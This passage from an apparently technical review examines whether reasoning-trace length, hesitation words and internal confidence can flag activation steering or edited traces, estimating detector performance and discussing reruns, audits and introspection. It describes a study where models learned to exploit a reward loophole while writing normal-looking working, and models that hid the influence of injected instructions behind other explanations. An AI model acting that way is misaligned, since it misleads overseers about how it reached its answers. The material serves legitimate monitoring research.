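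*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt 16 times on two models that don't write separate traces. Response lengths typically differed from the median for their prompt by 11.5 to 18.2 percent, depending on the model and the type of task. In six example prompts, the longest response was about two to four times the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports much more variation. Across 1,000 chat prompts run 100 times each, the standard deviation of response length for a prompt was on average 1.09 times the mean.

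To compare these results on a log scale, suppose that lengths for a single prompt follow a log-normal distribution, so that their logarithms follow a normal one. The standard deviation of the natural log of length is then

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{\text{mean distance from median}}{\text{median}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \text{CV}^2\right)},$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean.

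| Prompts | Spread $\sigma$ | One standard deviation above the median | Chance of a response at least 1.67 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding, long texts and chat, 16 runs each | 0.14 to 0.23 | 1.16 to 1.26 times as long | About 1% or less |
| 1,000 chat prompts, 100 runs each | 0.88 | 2.4 times as long | 28% |

The figure of 1.67 is the average length ratio when Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call. An increase of that size in a single trace would be quite unusual under the smaller estimate of the spread, but under the larger one it would happen by chance in more than a quarter of runs. The two estimates differ by a factor of about four or more even though both include chat prompts, so operators would have to measure the spread for their own model and task.

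The log-normal assumption probably understates how common extreme lengths are. A log-normal distribution fitted the response lengths for only 60 percent of the chat prompts, whereas a similar distribution with more very long and very short responses fitted 93 percent. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports a case where Qwen3-4B-Instruct's response lengths for a single problem had two peaks. The model may sometimes have recalled a memorised solution and sometimes worked the problem out. A long response might then just belong to the peak at longer lengths.

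None of these figures comes from the traces of reasoning models, which could vary either more or less. But Arthur's results suggest that a single trace is a noisy measurement, since the estimates for three reasoning models took 8 to 19 runs to stabilize.

Turning off random sampling doesn't remove all variation between responses. *RCCM* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same requests with the models set to always choose the most likely token. Only 230 of the 960 new responses matched the original text exactly. The researchers couldn't identify the source of the variation.

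Averages over many requests are much more reliable. If log lengths vary by chance with a spread of $\sigma$, the log of the ratio between two averages, each over $n$ requests, has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With 100 requests, as in the steering experiments, this error is 0.13 for the wider spread in the table and about 0.03 for the narrower one.

By this measure, the increases of more than 60 percent in four steering conditions are well beyond chance with either spread. The increases of 24, 27 and 30 percent are clear with the narrower spread but amount to only about two standard errors with the wider one. GLM-Z1-9B's 4 percent increase on When2Call could easily be chance with either spread. These figures are rough because the reported ratios use ordinary averages, which a few very long traces can affect more than they would affect averages of logarithms.

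### Controls for each cause

Running the same prompt with and without an intervention removes several of these causes, because the problem's difficulty, the model's training and the settings stay the same. The length can still differ because of chance or the intervention's side effects, including the general disturbance that made even random noise increase hesitation. Someone with a single trace has to estimate the effect of nearly every cause in this table from other requests.

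| Cause of a long trace | Expected pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Long traces with and without the intervention | Compare each prompt with itself |
| Failure | Longer traces before wrong answers, sometimes with more hedging or repetition | Compare wrong answers with the same wrong answers to the same prompt, over many runs |
| Uncertainty | Longer traces on prompts where repeated answers disagree | Match prompts on agreement between runs without the intervention |
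| Training | A different usual length for each model or version | Measure a new baseline after every update |
| Effort settings and requests for detail | Longer traces on all requests with that setting or wording | Record both and compare only traces that share them |
| Token limit | Many traces that stop at the same length, which hides further growth | Raise the limit or report these traces separately |
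| No valid answer | Long traces that shrink when the prompt lets the model decline | Add that permission and run the prompt again |
| Push along a length direction | Opposite pushes change length in opposite ways | Remove the length direction from the steering vector |
| Loops | The same phrases recur without progress | Measure repetition and report results with and without repetitive traces |
| General disturbance | Pushes unrelated to the decision also lengthen traces | Steer equally hard in random directions and towards the early decision |
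| Chance | Different lengths for the same prompt | Repeat each prompt and average the log lengths |

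## Hesitation words and internal confidence compared with length

Reasoning can be long without being hesitant. In the letter-counting experiment, a model could go through 60 letters one at a time without expressing doubt. A short trace can also be full of doubt. An operator can therefore also look at hesitation words, changes in the model's stated answer, and the model's confidence in that answer. Any of these would be more useful than length if it responded to conflict but not to ordinary uncertainty.

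### Three measures on one trace

Hesitation markers are words such as "wait" or "hmm", hedges such as "maybe", and restarts. Their density is the number of markers per 100 words, so a long trace doesn't score higher just because it contains more text. A reversal is a change in the trace's stated answer. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer at a given point in the trace. Researchers can measure it by stopping the trace there and reading the probabilities of the possible answers, or estimate it from the model's activations with a probe.

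Here is an invented 50-word trace from a model that has to say whether 91 is prime:

> Is 91 prime? It's odd, and 3 and 5 don't divide it. So the answer is yes. Wait, I haven't tried 7 yet. Seven times 13 is 91. So the answer is no. Hmm, let me check that. Seventy plus 21 does make 91. So the answer is no.

The trace contains two markers, "Wait" and "Hmm", so the density is 4 per 100 words. The stated answer is "yes", then "no", then "no" again, which makes one reversal. For confidence, suppose that stopping the trace after each answer gives "no" a probability of 0.30, then 0.95, then 0.97.

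"Wait" and "Hmm" count equally towards the density, but the model wrote "Wait" when it was leaning towards the wrong answer and "Hmm" when it was already 95 percent sure of the right one. The scores don't show whether the model was in conflict. A probability of 0.30 when it first said "yes" is consistent with strong support for both answers or little support for either.

### Counting hesitation words

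Counting hesitation words requires a list of them. *TrigReason* (2026) built its list by having a language model pick out hesitant steps in 960 traces from two small reasoning models, then keeping the phrases that were common in those steps and consistently expressed hesitation. A list like this may not fit other models, because models differ in the phrases they use.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, built a separate list for each model from 90 of its traces. They also counted phrases that express checking, such as "let me check", and scored each trace by

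$$\frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks} + 1}.$$

The idea is that a doubt matters less if the model then checks it. If "wait", "hmm" and "check" were all on the lists, the trace about 91 would score $2/(1+1) = 1$.

They tested how well this score predicted wrong answers from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For three commercial models, they had only the provider's summary of each trace. These are the average AUROCs:

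| Measure | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges relative to checks | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Confidence the model reports when asked | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Length | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hedges and reported confidence combined | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Length and reported confidence combined | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Hedging predicts errors better than length does on full traces, but no better on summaries, which probably leave out much of the hesitation. Once reported confidence is included, the overall difference between hedging and length is small enough to be due to chance.

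Traces with no hedges were correct 96 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for all traces. But 53 percent of the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges, compared with 1 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an operator would need a baseline for each model, as with length.

Hedging in the answer itself is a weaker signal. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so a model had to choose a meaning to answer them. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as other wrong answers did, and only 27 of 471 attempts stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Such questions can put several answers in competition, so hedging may reveal little about that competition.

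Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often began sentences with markers such as "wait" and "but" even after it had settled on an answer. Together with the earlier finding by Boppana and colleagues that models reconsider less when they are confident throughout, this suggests that markers help identify which traces involved uncertainty, but not when the model was uncertain.

Hesitation and errors often go together. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studies models that classify classroom conversations, reports that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in the reasoning behind wrong labels. But hesitation can also occur without conflict, since random noise made Ward and colleagues' model write "wait" more often.

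Hesitation words could also miss conflicts that length reveals. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B into unjustified tool calls, its reasoning traces grew longer, but the judges rarely saw wavering. An operator would have been more likely to notice the change by counting tokens than by counting hesitation words.

### Changing a model's confidence

Steering can show whether low confidence causes hesitation. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label sentences in traces for 500 tasks by what the model was doing, such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). They then subtracted the model's overall average activation from the average activation for each kind of sentence.

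On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made distilled DeepSeek-R1 models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector had a similar effect on expressions of uncertainty. But a vector built from hesitant sentences might work just by making hesitant words more likely, without changing how confident the model is.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* avoided this problem by building its vector from confidence ratings. The study examined answer proposals, sentences in which a model reaches an answer and could stop. After each proposal, it added a prompt for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then built the vector from the difference between high and low ratings.

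Their three models, each with 32 billion parameters, proposed only one distinct answer in 84 to 89 percent of traces, but repeated it, proposing it about five to nine times on average before stopping. Backtracking words such as "wait" or "but" followed more than half of the proposals that came before the last one. Most traces therefore contained many backtracking words even though the model never changed its answer.

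Adding or subtracting the confidence vector at the last token of a proposal changed the chance that a backtracking word came next. Lower confidence raised it by 36 to 42 percentage points, and higher confidence reduced it by 22 to 34. The researchers then kept steering while the models continued writing. The table shows the changes after proposals in the middle of a trace, at strengths chosen to have little effect on accuracy:

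| Model | Less confident: tokens | Less confident: proposals | More confident: tokens | More confident: proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +3,472 | +6.0 | −1,906 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2,183 | +4.9 | −618 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1,446 | −4.4 |

General disturbance can't easily explain this, because pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects. But it may explain the results at higher strengths. Tripling the push towards confidence in Qwen3-32B made its continuations 2,170 tokens longer instead of shorter, and accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points.

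The confidence vector also differs from a vector for stopping. The researchers built a stopping vector from the difference between final and earlier proposals, and it was nearly at right angles to the confidence vector. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did but had far less effect on the models' confidence ratings. So at least two largely separate internal changes can lengthen a trace, and the token count doesn't show which one occurred.

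### Written and internal confidence

The same researchers compared steering with changes to the text. They took proposals that a model had followed with a backtracking word and added either a neutral sentence that repeated the answer or a sentence that stated it confidently. In a separate condition, they left the text alone and steered at the last token of the proposal. These are the increases, in percentage points, in how often the model ended its reasoning within the next 128 tokens:

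| Model | Neutral sentence | Confident sentence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.2 | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.2 | 27.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23.8 | 44.2 | 26.2 |

The confident sentence had the largest effect, but much of that came from merely repeating the answer. If you subtract the effect of the neutral sentence, the confident wording accounts for 9.7, 9.1 and 20.4 points, less than steering does in every model.

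Steering Qwen3-32B's internal confidence with a vector did more to keep it reasoning than adding hesitation words. Adding an unsure sentence to its final proposals made it 4.6 percentage points less likely to stop soon afterwards, while steering made it 27.8 points less likely. The comparison depends on how strongly the researchers steered, since there is no way to give a sentence and a vector the same strength.

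Steering also doesn't show how much a model relies on this confidence when it isn't steered. In unsteered traces, activations along the confidence vector predicted fairly well whether Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B would stop after a proposal, but not at all for the distilled model. Models also sometimes stopped without being confident, by writing that they had spent long enough on the problem.

These experiments make it harder to treat hesitation as a sign of conflict. Lowering confidence doesn't push the model towards any particular rival answer, yet it made traces longer and increased backtracking, so ordinary uncertainty seems to be enough to produce a long, hesitant trace. Lowering confidence usually didn't change the answer. When Olmo 3 continued from a wrong proposal it was able to correct, it ended with the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time without steering and 73 percent with lowered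 confidence.

### How settled an action is

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed a model's choices more closely. GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through a small grid, picking up a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. At each step it wrote a trace and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers stopped the traces at up to 80 points each, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. They measured how settled the choice was by

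$$1 - \frac{H}{\log 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

which is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when one move is certain.

This score can't distinguish a two-way conflict from more diffuse uncertainty. A model scores 0.5 if it gives left and right 50 percent each, and almost the same if it gives left 81 percent and divides the rest equally among the other three moves.

The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, though some of these changes may have been tiny shifts between moves with nearly equal probabilities. The preference typically settled about halfway through the trace, at 32 percent in the shortest quarter of traces and 60 percent in the longest. Longer traces therefore had a larger share of their length before the preference settled, but this doesn't necessarily indicate conflict between moves. Before that point, 68 percent of the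 model's sentences were about reading the grid, so it may often have had no good reason yet to prefer any move.

Okcu and colleagues then trained a readout, a more flexible kind of probe, to predict how settled the choice was from the activations of up to 12 recent tokens. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cases in the same order. A baseline they call a "length oracle" reached 0.64, and one based on position in the trace reached 0.37.

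The paper doesn't explain how the researchers built the length baseline, so this comparison doesn't establish that activations are only slightly better than reasoning length. The word "oracle" suggests that the baseline used information that isn't available while the model is writing, such as the final length of the trace. Combined with the current position, that would show how much of the trace was left, and choices become more settled towards the end. A correlation of 0.64 could then come mostly from knowing when the trace would end. The study also doesn't report how well the readout and length work together, so we can't tell how much the activations add.

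The activations were much less useful for controlling the choice. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as steering equally hard in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in only 20.8 percent of cases. Adding one sentence that called the second-choice move correct switched the choice in 62.5 percent of cases when the model was at least 95 percent sure, and in every case when it was less than 70 percent sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

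This result is compatible with the tool-calling experiments, in which Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model between two broad kinds of action throughout the whole trace. Okcu and colleagues changed only the last few tokens, when the model could still use everything it had written before. They also had no vector they knew would work on this model, so the failure may be due more to their vectors than to the activations. But the result shows that a readout can track how settled a decision is without identifying something that controls the decision.

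### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

A single confidence reading doesn't show how the model reached that point. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) instead measured uncertainty at every token, about both the next token and the eventual answer. It used three measures: entropy; $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token or answer in question; and an estimate of how much that probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different.

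This gave six series of numbers for each trace. The researchers summarised each series by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They used these 30 features, which they call an uncertainty profile, to predict whether the answer would be correct.

For five small models, the AUROC on grade-school maths problems ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 with the simpler of the paper's two classifiers. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, though 300 tokens may be most of the trace for an easy problem. On logic problems, the AUROC varied more, from 0.519 to 0.799. Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong traces and usually fell less as the model wrote. The paper's abstract and detailed results both report this difference in slope, but its discussion section reports the opposite.

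The profile predicts errors, but a high, flat one could come from either conflict or a lack of knowledge. A rise in uncertainty followed by a fall might help to detect a reversed early decision. Because $p(1-p)$ is the same for 0.03 and 0.97, uncertainty starts low when the model strongly favors the opposite answer. It rises to a peak as the model switches answers, then falls as the model comes to strongly favor the new one. If the model starts out giving two answers equal probability, uncertainty begins at the peak and only falls.

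The averages for the beginning, middle and end would show this difference, but the slope alone wouldn't, because a straight line fitted to a symmetrical rise and fall is flat. Grünefeld and colleagues didn't steer their models, so their experiments don't test the idea. The same rise and fall would appear when a model corrects a wrong first guess, and it might not appear if steering changed the decision before the trace began.

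### A test that separates conflict from uncertainty

None of these studies varied conflict while holding uncertainty fixed. An experimenter could do this by running each tool request three times, once without steering, once with a push against the early decision, and once with a push towards lower confidence that favours neither action. The pushes should be weak enough that the model is right about equally often in all three conditions, so that extra mistakes can't explain the results. The experimenter would also need to build the confidence vector from tool requests, because the existing one comes from proposed answers to maths and multiple-choice questions.

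If the push that creates opposition raises a measure (length, hesitation or the number of reversals) more than the push that lowers confidence does, that measure responds to conflict itself. If both pushes have the same effect, the measure can't separate conflict from uncertainty. The same design works for prompt conflict, where one version includes two documents that contradict each other and the other includes two equally long documents that don't help. Again, the experimenter should choose questions so that accuracy is the same in both versions.

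Weak pushes will probably have small effects, so the test needs many traces. Suppose opposition makes traces 10 percent longer than lowered confidence does. If chance variation in length has a spread of 0.23 on the log scale, as the smaller estimates suggest, the experimenter would need about 90 traces per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the spread is 0.88, the larger estimate, the experimenter would need about 1,300 per version.

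The experimenter should also train a separate probe for each action, using cases where that action had strong or weak support, regardless of the support for the other. Unlike a single probe for tool calls, these could show whether both actions have strong support. If an opposing push creates conflict, both readings should be high, whereas if the model is merely unsure, at least one should be low.

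## Using reasoning length to detect anomalies and tampering

The argument's fourth premise is that opposition lengthens traces noticeably in the cases that matter. An operator might want to flag one odd decision, such as a volume call made in response to a song request, check whether a model deployed last month has changed, or show that someone altered the activations or the trace. A flag is useful if it's right often enough to be worth checking. Showing tampering requires ruling out every innocent cause of a long trace, which length alone can't do.

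There seems to be no published test of reasoning length as a detector of steering or edited traces. But we can estimate how well such a detector would work, because researchers have measured most of the quantities that determine its performance.

### Building a detector

The operator first trains a predictor of log length from the prompt, using runs that they know nobody has tampered with, all from one model with the same settings. Wang and colleagues, who predict response lengths to help servers schedule requests, trained on the median of 16 runs of each prompt because one very long run can distort an average. On Qwen2.5-7B, their average error was 61 tokens, compared with 132 for a guess that ignored the prompt. Their predictor used the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The operator would have to take those activations from a trusted copy, since steering in the deployed model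 could change the prediction along with the reasoning trace.

For each new run, the operator then calculates the residual,

$$r = \ln L - \ln \hat{L},$$

where $L$ is the actual length and $\hat{L}$ the predicted one. A trace of 700 tokens with a prediction of 400 has a residual of $\ln 1.75 \approx 0.56$.

The last step is to choose a threshold, for example the residual that only 1 percent of untouched runs exceed. The operator should set it by counting runs rather than by fitting a normal curve, because very long traces are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The operator should also check the threshold on untouched runs that weren't used for training. A thousand such runs would give only about ten false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Each kind of task needs its own threshold because the link between length and mistakes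 varied so much across benchmarks.

How well the detector works depends mostly on the spread of the residuals. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating that spread. Commercial services charge for reasoning that customers can't see, and the paper's system, PALACE, checks whether the number of tokens billed is plausible. It uses a small language model to estimate reasoning length from the prompt and the answer. The researchers tested it on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of that model. In one typical configuration, the estimate was within 33 percent of the true length for 87 percent of general questions, 62 percent of maths problems, 60 percent of coding problems and 59 percent of medical questions.

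If the errors in log length follow a normal distribution centred on zero, these figures imply a spread of about 0.2 for general questions and 0.4 for the other three. A detector might do slightly worse because, unlike PALACE, it shouldn't use the answer to predict length. Tampering often changes the answer, and a prediction based on the new answer could include part of the extra length.

### How many altered runs it would catch

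Suppose, purely as an illustration, that tampering multiplies the length of every trace by 1.75. This is towards the top of the range for steering, where the average increases ran from 4 to 106 percent. If the residuals have a spread of $\sigma$, then

$$d = \frac{\ln 1.75}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(d - 2.33),$$

where 2.33 puts the threshold at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The table also assumes that one run in 1,000 is altered. Its last column is for an operator who averages the residuals of several runs, all of them altered.

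| Spread $\sigma$ | AUROC | Altered runs caught | Alarms that are real | Runs to average to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (general questions) | 0.98 | 68% | 6.4% | 3 |
| 0.4 (maths, coding, medical) | 0.84 | 18% | 1.7% | 11 |
| 0.6 (a more pessimistic guess) | 0.75 | 8% | 0.8% | 25 |
| 0.88 (the chat prompts with the widest chance variation) | 0.67 | 5% | 0.5% | 54 |

If the spread is 0.4 and 100 of an operator's 100,000 decisions are altered, the detector would catch 18 of them and raise 999 false alarms. A stricter threshold doesn't help much. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 4 percent of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 95 of the 100 altered decisions. Even if a detector caught every altered decision, only 9 percent of its alarms would be real at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

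An AUROC of 0.84 sounds much better than this because it does not account for how rare the altered runs are. Althoubi found a similar gap between ranking answers well and making better decisions. Weighting the votes of repeated runs by confidence signals such as length did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

The result also depends heavily on how much the tampering lengthens the trace. With a spread of 0.4, the detector would catch about 30 percent of altered runs at the largest average increase from steering. At the smallest, it would catch 1.3 percent, barely better than picking runs at random. The flipped injections in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call would be almost as hard to catch.

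So the fourth premise fails for single decisions if tampering is rare and the operator knows only the reasoning length. The flagged decisions in the example are still about 17 times as likely to have been altered as randomly chosen ones, which could justify a quick second check.

### Running the same prompt again

The most useful second check is to rerun the prompt on a trusted copy of the model, because a predictor may underestimate a prompt that always takes a lot of reasoning, and reruns show this immediately. The remaining variation is chance differences between runs of the same prompt, which Arthur measured for three reasoning models on the story questions. At the recommended settings, the typical spread in log length was 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.28 for Qwen3-32B and 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B.

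If the operator compares one suspect trace with the average of ten reruns, the spread of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/10}$. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this comparison would catch 63 percent of altered traces from DeepSeek-R1, 34 percent from Qwen3-32B and 14 percent from GPT-OSS-20B, again assuming that tampering multiplies length by 1.75. Trace length may vary more between runs on longer problems than it does on Arthur's short stories.

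The settings also have to match. When Arthur raised the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) from 1 to 2, the spread for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.42 to 1.63. Removing the randomness doesn't solve this, because it led to more traces that were extremely long, some of them loops.

If the tampering is still in place, the operator can also rerun the prompt on the suspect deployment and compare average reasoning lengths. Catching 99 percent of cases would take about 6 runs on each side for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for Qwen3-32B and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B.

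But an operator who has reruns from a trusted copy can compare decisions as well as lengths. If the trusted copy declines to play "Baby Shark" in nineteen of twenty runs, a volume call is suspicious however long its trace was. Length is most useful when the decision stayed the same, as in the resisted cases, or when it helps the operator choose which few prompts to rerun.

### Noticing that a deployed model has changed

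Averaging detects a change much more reliably when the change affects every run. Suppose an operator runs the same 100 test prompts once before and once after a suspected change. With Arthur's figures, they would have a 99 percent chance of detecting an average increase of 14 percent in the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces, or 32 percent in GPT-OSS-20B's, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Six or seven of the eight average increases from steering were larger than 14 percent, so the fourth premise can hold for groups of runs.

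Average reasoning length is of little use for detecting rare tampering. If tampering affects one run in ten and multiplies its length by 1.75, the average log length rises by only 0.056. With a spread of 0.4, an operator would need about 1,200 runs to detect that reliably. If it affects one run in 1,000, they would need about 11 million. Long before they collected that many, errors in the predictor would hide the effect. PALACE's estimates, summed over whole datasets, were still off by 6 to 14 percent in the configuration described above.

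A change in length is also weak evidence of its cause. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines services that secretly replace the advertised model with a cheaper one, and notes that compressing or fine-tuning a model can also subtly change its behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers alter their outputs through settings such as temperature, limits on which words the model may pick, and default system prompts. Its method distinguishes these changes from model replacement because a change of settings tends to shift all the responses, whereas replacing the model for some requests leaves individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The method uses the probability of the text, not its length, but an operator who monitors length could likewise check whether all traces have grown or only a few.

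The closest work to a direct test of length as a sign of manipulation is an audit of visible answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied providers that secretly make a model wordier to charge customers for more tokens. The manipulations they tested made answers at least ten times as long on average, but they considered absolute length unreliable because it varies so much between questions and models.

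The audit sent each question twice, the second time with a request that encouraged a longer answer. A normal service responds with a much longer answer, while one that is already inflating its answers has little room to add more. A question scored 2 if the second answer was no longer than the first, 1 if it was up to 60 percent longer, and 0 otherwise. The audit used 20 questions and raised an alarm if the three highest scores added up to at least 3. Across four open-weight models, it caught an average of 85.1 percent of manipulated services, with false alarms below 2 percent. It also flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, though nobody outside those companies knows which of them were inflating their answers.

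This audit works without a trusted copy because each question provides its own baseline. But the manipulation was designed to add length, and it added far more than steering does. It also lengthened answers rather than reasoning. The result is therefore encouraging for the use of paired questions and group averages, but it provides little evidence about whether reasoning length would reveal opposition inside a model.

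Another experiment compared the reasoning length of models directly and found that it didn't reveal cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on problems with a loophole that let them earn rewards without solving the problem. In one version, the number in front of each maths problem was secretly its answer. The models learned to copy the number while writing what looked like ordinary working. During training, their traces changed in length much as those of models trained without the loophole did.

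The researchers could detect cheating from how early the model could answer. They forced it to answer early and measured how much of its reasoning trace it needed to earn the reward. A cheating model needed very little. In one test on maths problems, this method came close to a perfect score for identifying cheating responses, while a much larger language model that read the traces levelled off at about 0.7 out of 1.

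Cheating makes a problem easier, so there may have been no conflict to lengthen the trace. The experiment therefore doesn't count against the idea that conflict adds length. It does show that a model can change how it reaches its answers without a change in length that reveals it, and that forcing early answers can detect such a change. An operator could use the same technique to check whether a model's final decision differs from its early one.

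### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether anything has influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the reasoning trace an instruction to leave out an obvious choice. Some instructions included a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others an extreme one, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

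| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Influence admitted, extreme reason | Influence admitted, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences had a large effect on the lists, but the models usually gave some other explanation, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The true rates of admission may be somewhat higher, because the researchers appear to have asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the item was still on the list. If they had counted only the runs that changed, DeepSeek-R1's rate could have been as high as 63 percent for plausible reasons, though still only 7 percent for extreme ones. An operator therefore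 can't treat a normal-sounding explanation as evidence that nobody altered the trace. Hao and colleagues didn't study length, so their results don't show whether the insertions made the models write more.

Models also do poorly at detecting changes to their traces, even when warned that there may be some. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces from four open-weight models and asked the models which had changed. With a warning, the models were generally only a little better than chance, and often not significantly so, even when the second half of a trace had been deleted. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's trace as to their own, so any ability they had probably came from noticing odd text. When told that an irrelevant step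 had been inserted, they found it 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time, but they could rarely find a deleted or paraphrased step.

Changing a model's activations doesn't, at first, produce odd text that the model could notice. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether models can detect such changes anyway. The researchers told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations, then added a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In some cases, the model reported the injection before it had affected any of the model's text.

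*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about zero in that experiment, which matters more than the modest detection rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent and one run in 1,000 were altered, about one alarm in six would be real, compared with one in sixty when using reasoning length. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering. Their best result was 95.5 percent detection with no false alarms, on concepts not in the training data.

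Prompting can also improve detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default it reported no injection, although its activations contained clear signs of one, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Even with that small increase, if one run in 1,000 were altered, at most about 6 percent of alarms would be real.

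A "yes" may also not mean that the model has detected anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This fully explained its apparent ability to detect injections. The effect may not occur in larger models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell steered runs from untouched ones better than chance, but it also notes that a model might do this by recognising a side effect of steering, without monitoring its own states. That would be good enough for an operator, as long as real tampering had the same side effect.

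*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extended the experiment to 821 concepts. As its title suggests, a model may detect that something has happened without identifying what. The paper's detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic responses, which became more common as the steering got stronger.

All of these experiments asked the model about interference, which nobody does in ordinary use. In Ou's experiments, models had an injected belief about the user's request, and even a warning changed only their reasoning, not their behaviour. The models appeared to struggle with the conflict but then went along with the injected belief, often concluding that the user had changed their mind. A warning could therefore produce a hesitant and perhaps longer trace while the tampering still succeeded. The remaining clue was that the answer didn't match the original request.

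Spontaneous restarts, like those McKenzie and colleagues saw in Llama-3.3-70B, are the best sign of tampering that doesn't require asking the model a question. The researchers saw no restarts in unsteered responses, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.04 percent. Even at that rate, about 16 percent of alarms would be real if one response in 1,000 were steered. Restarts would therefore be a far better detector than length, but would still miss most steered responses. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate under steering from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. This would make restarts a better detector only if the instruction caused few restarts in unsteered responses.

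### Checking the activations and the text

An operator with access to the activations can look for unusual ones directly. A common method is to record the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from many untouched runs, then measure how far each new run is from their average with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary together. A small deviation in a direction that hardly ever varies counts for more than a large one in a direction that varies all the time. Reasoning length is a single number, whereas this distance takes in thousands.

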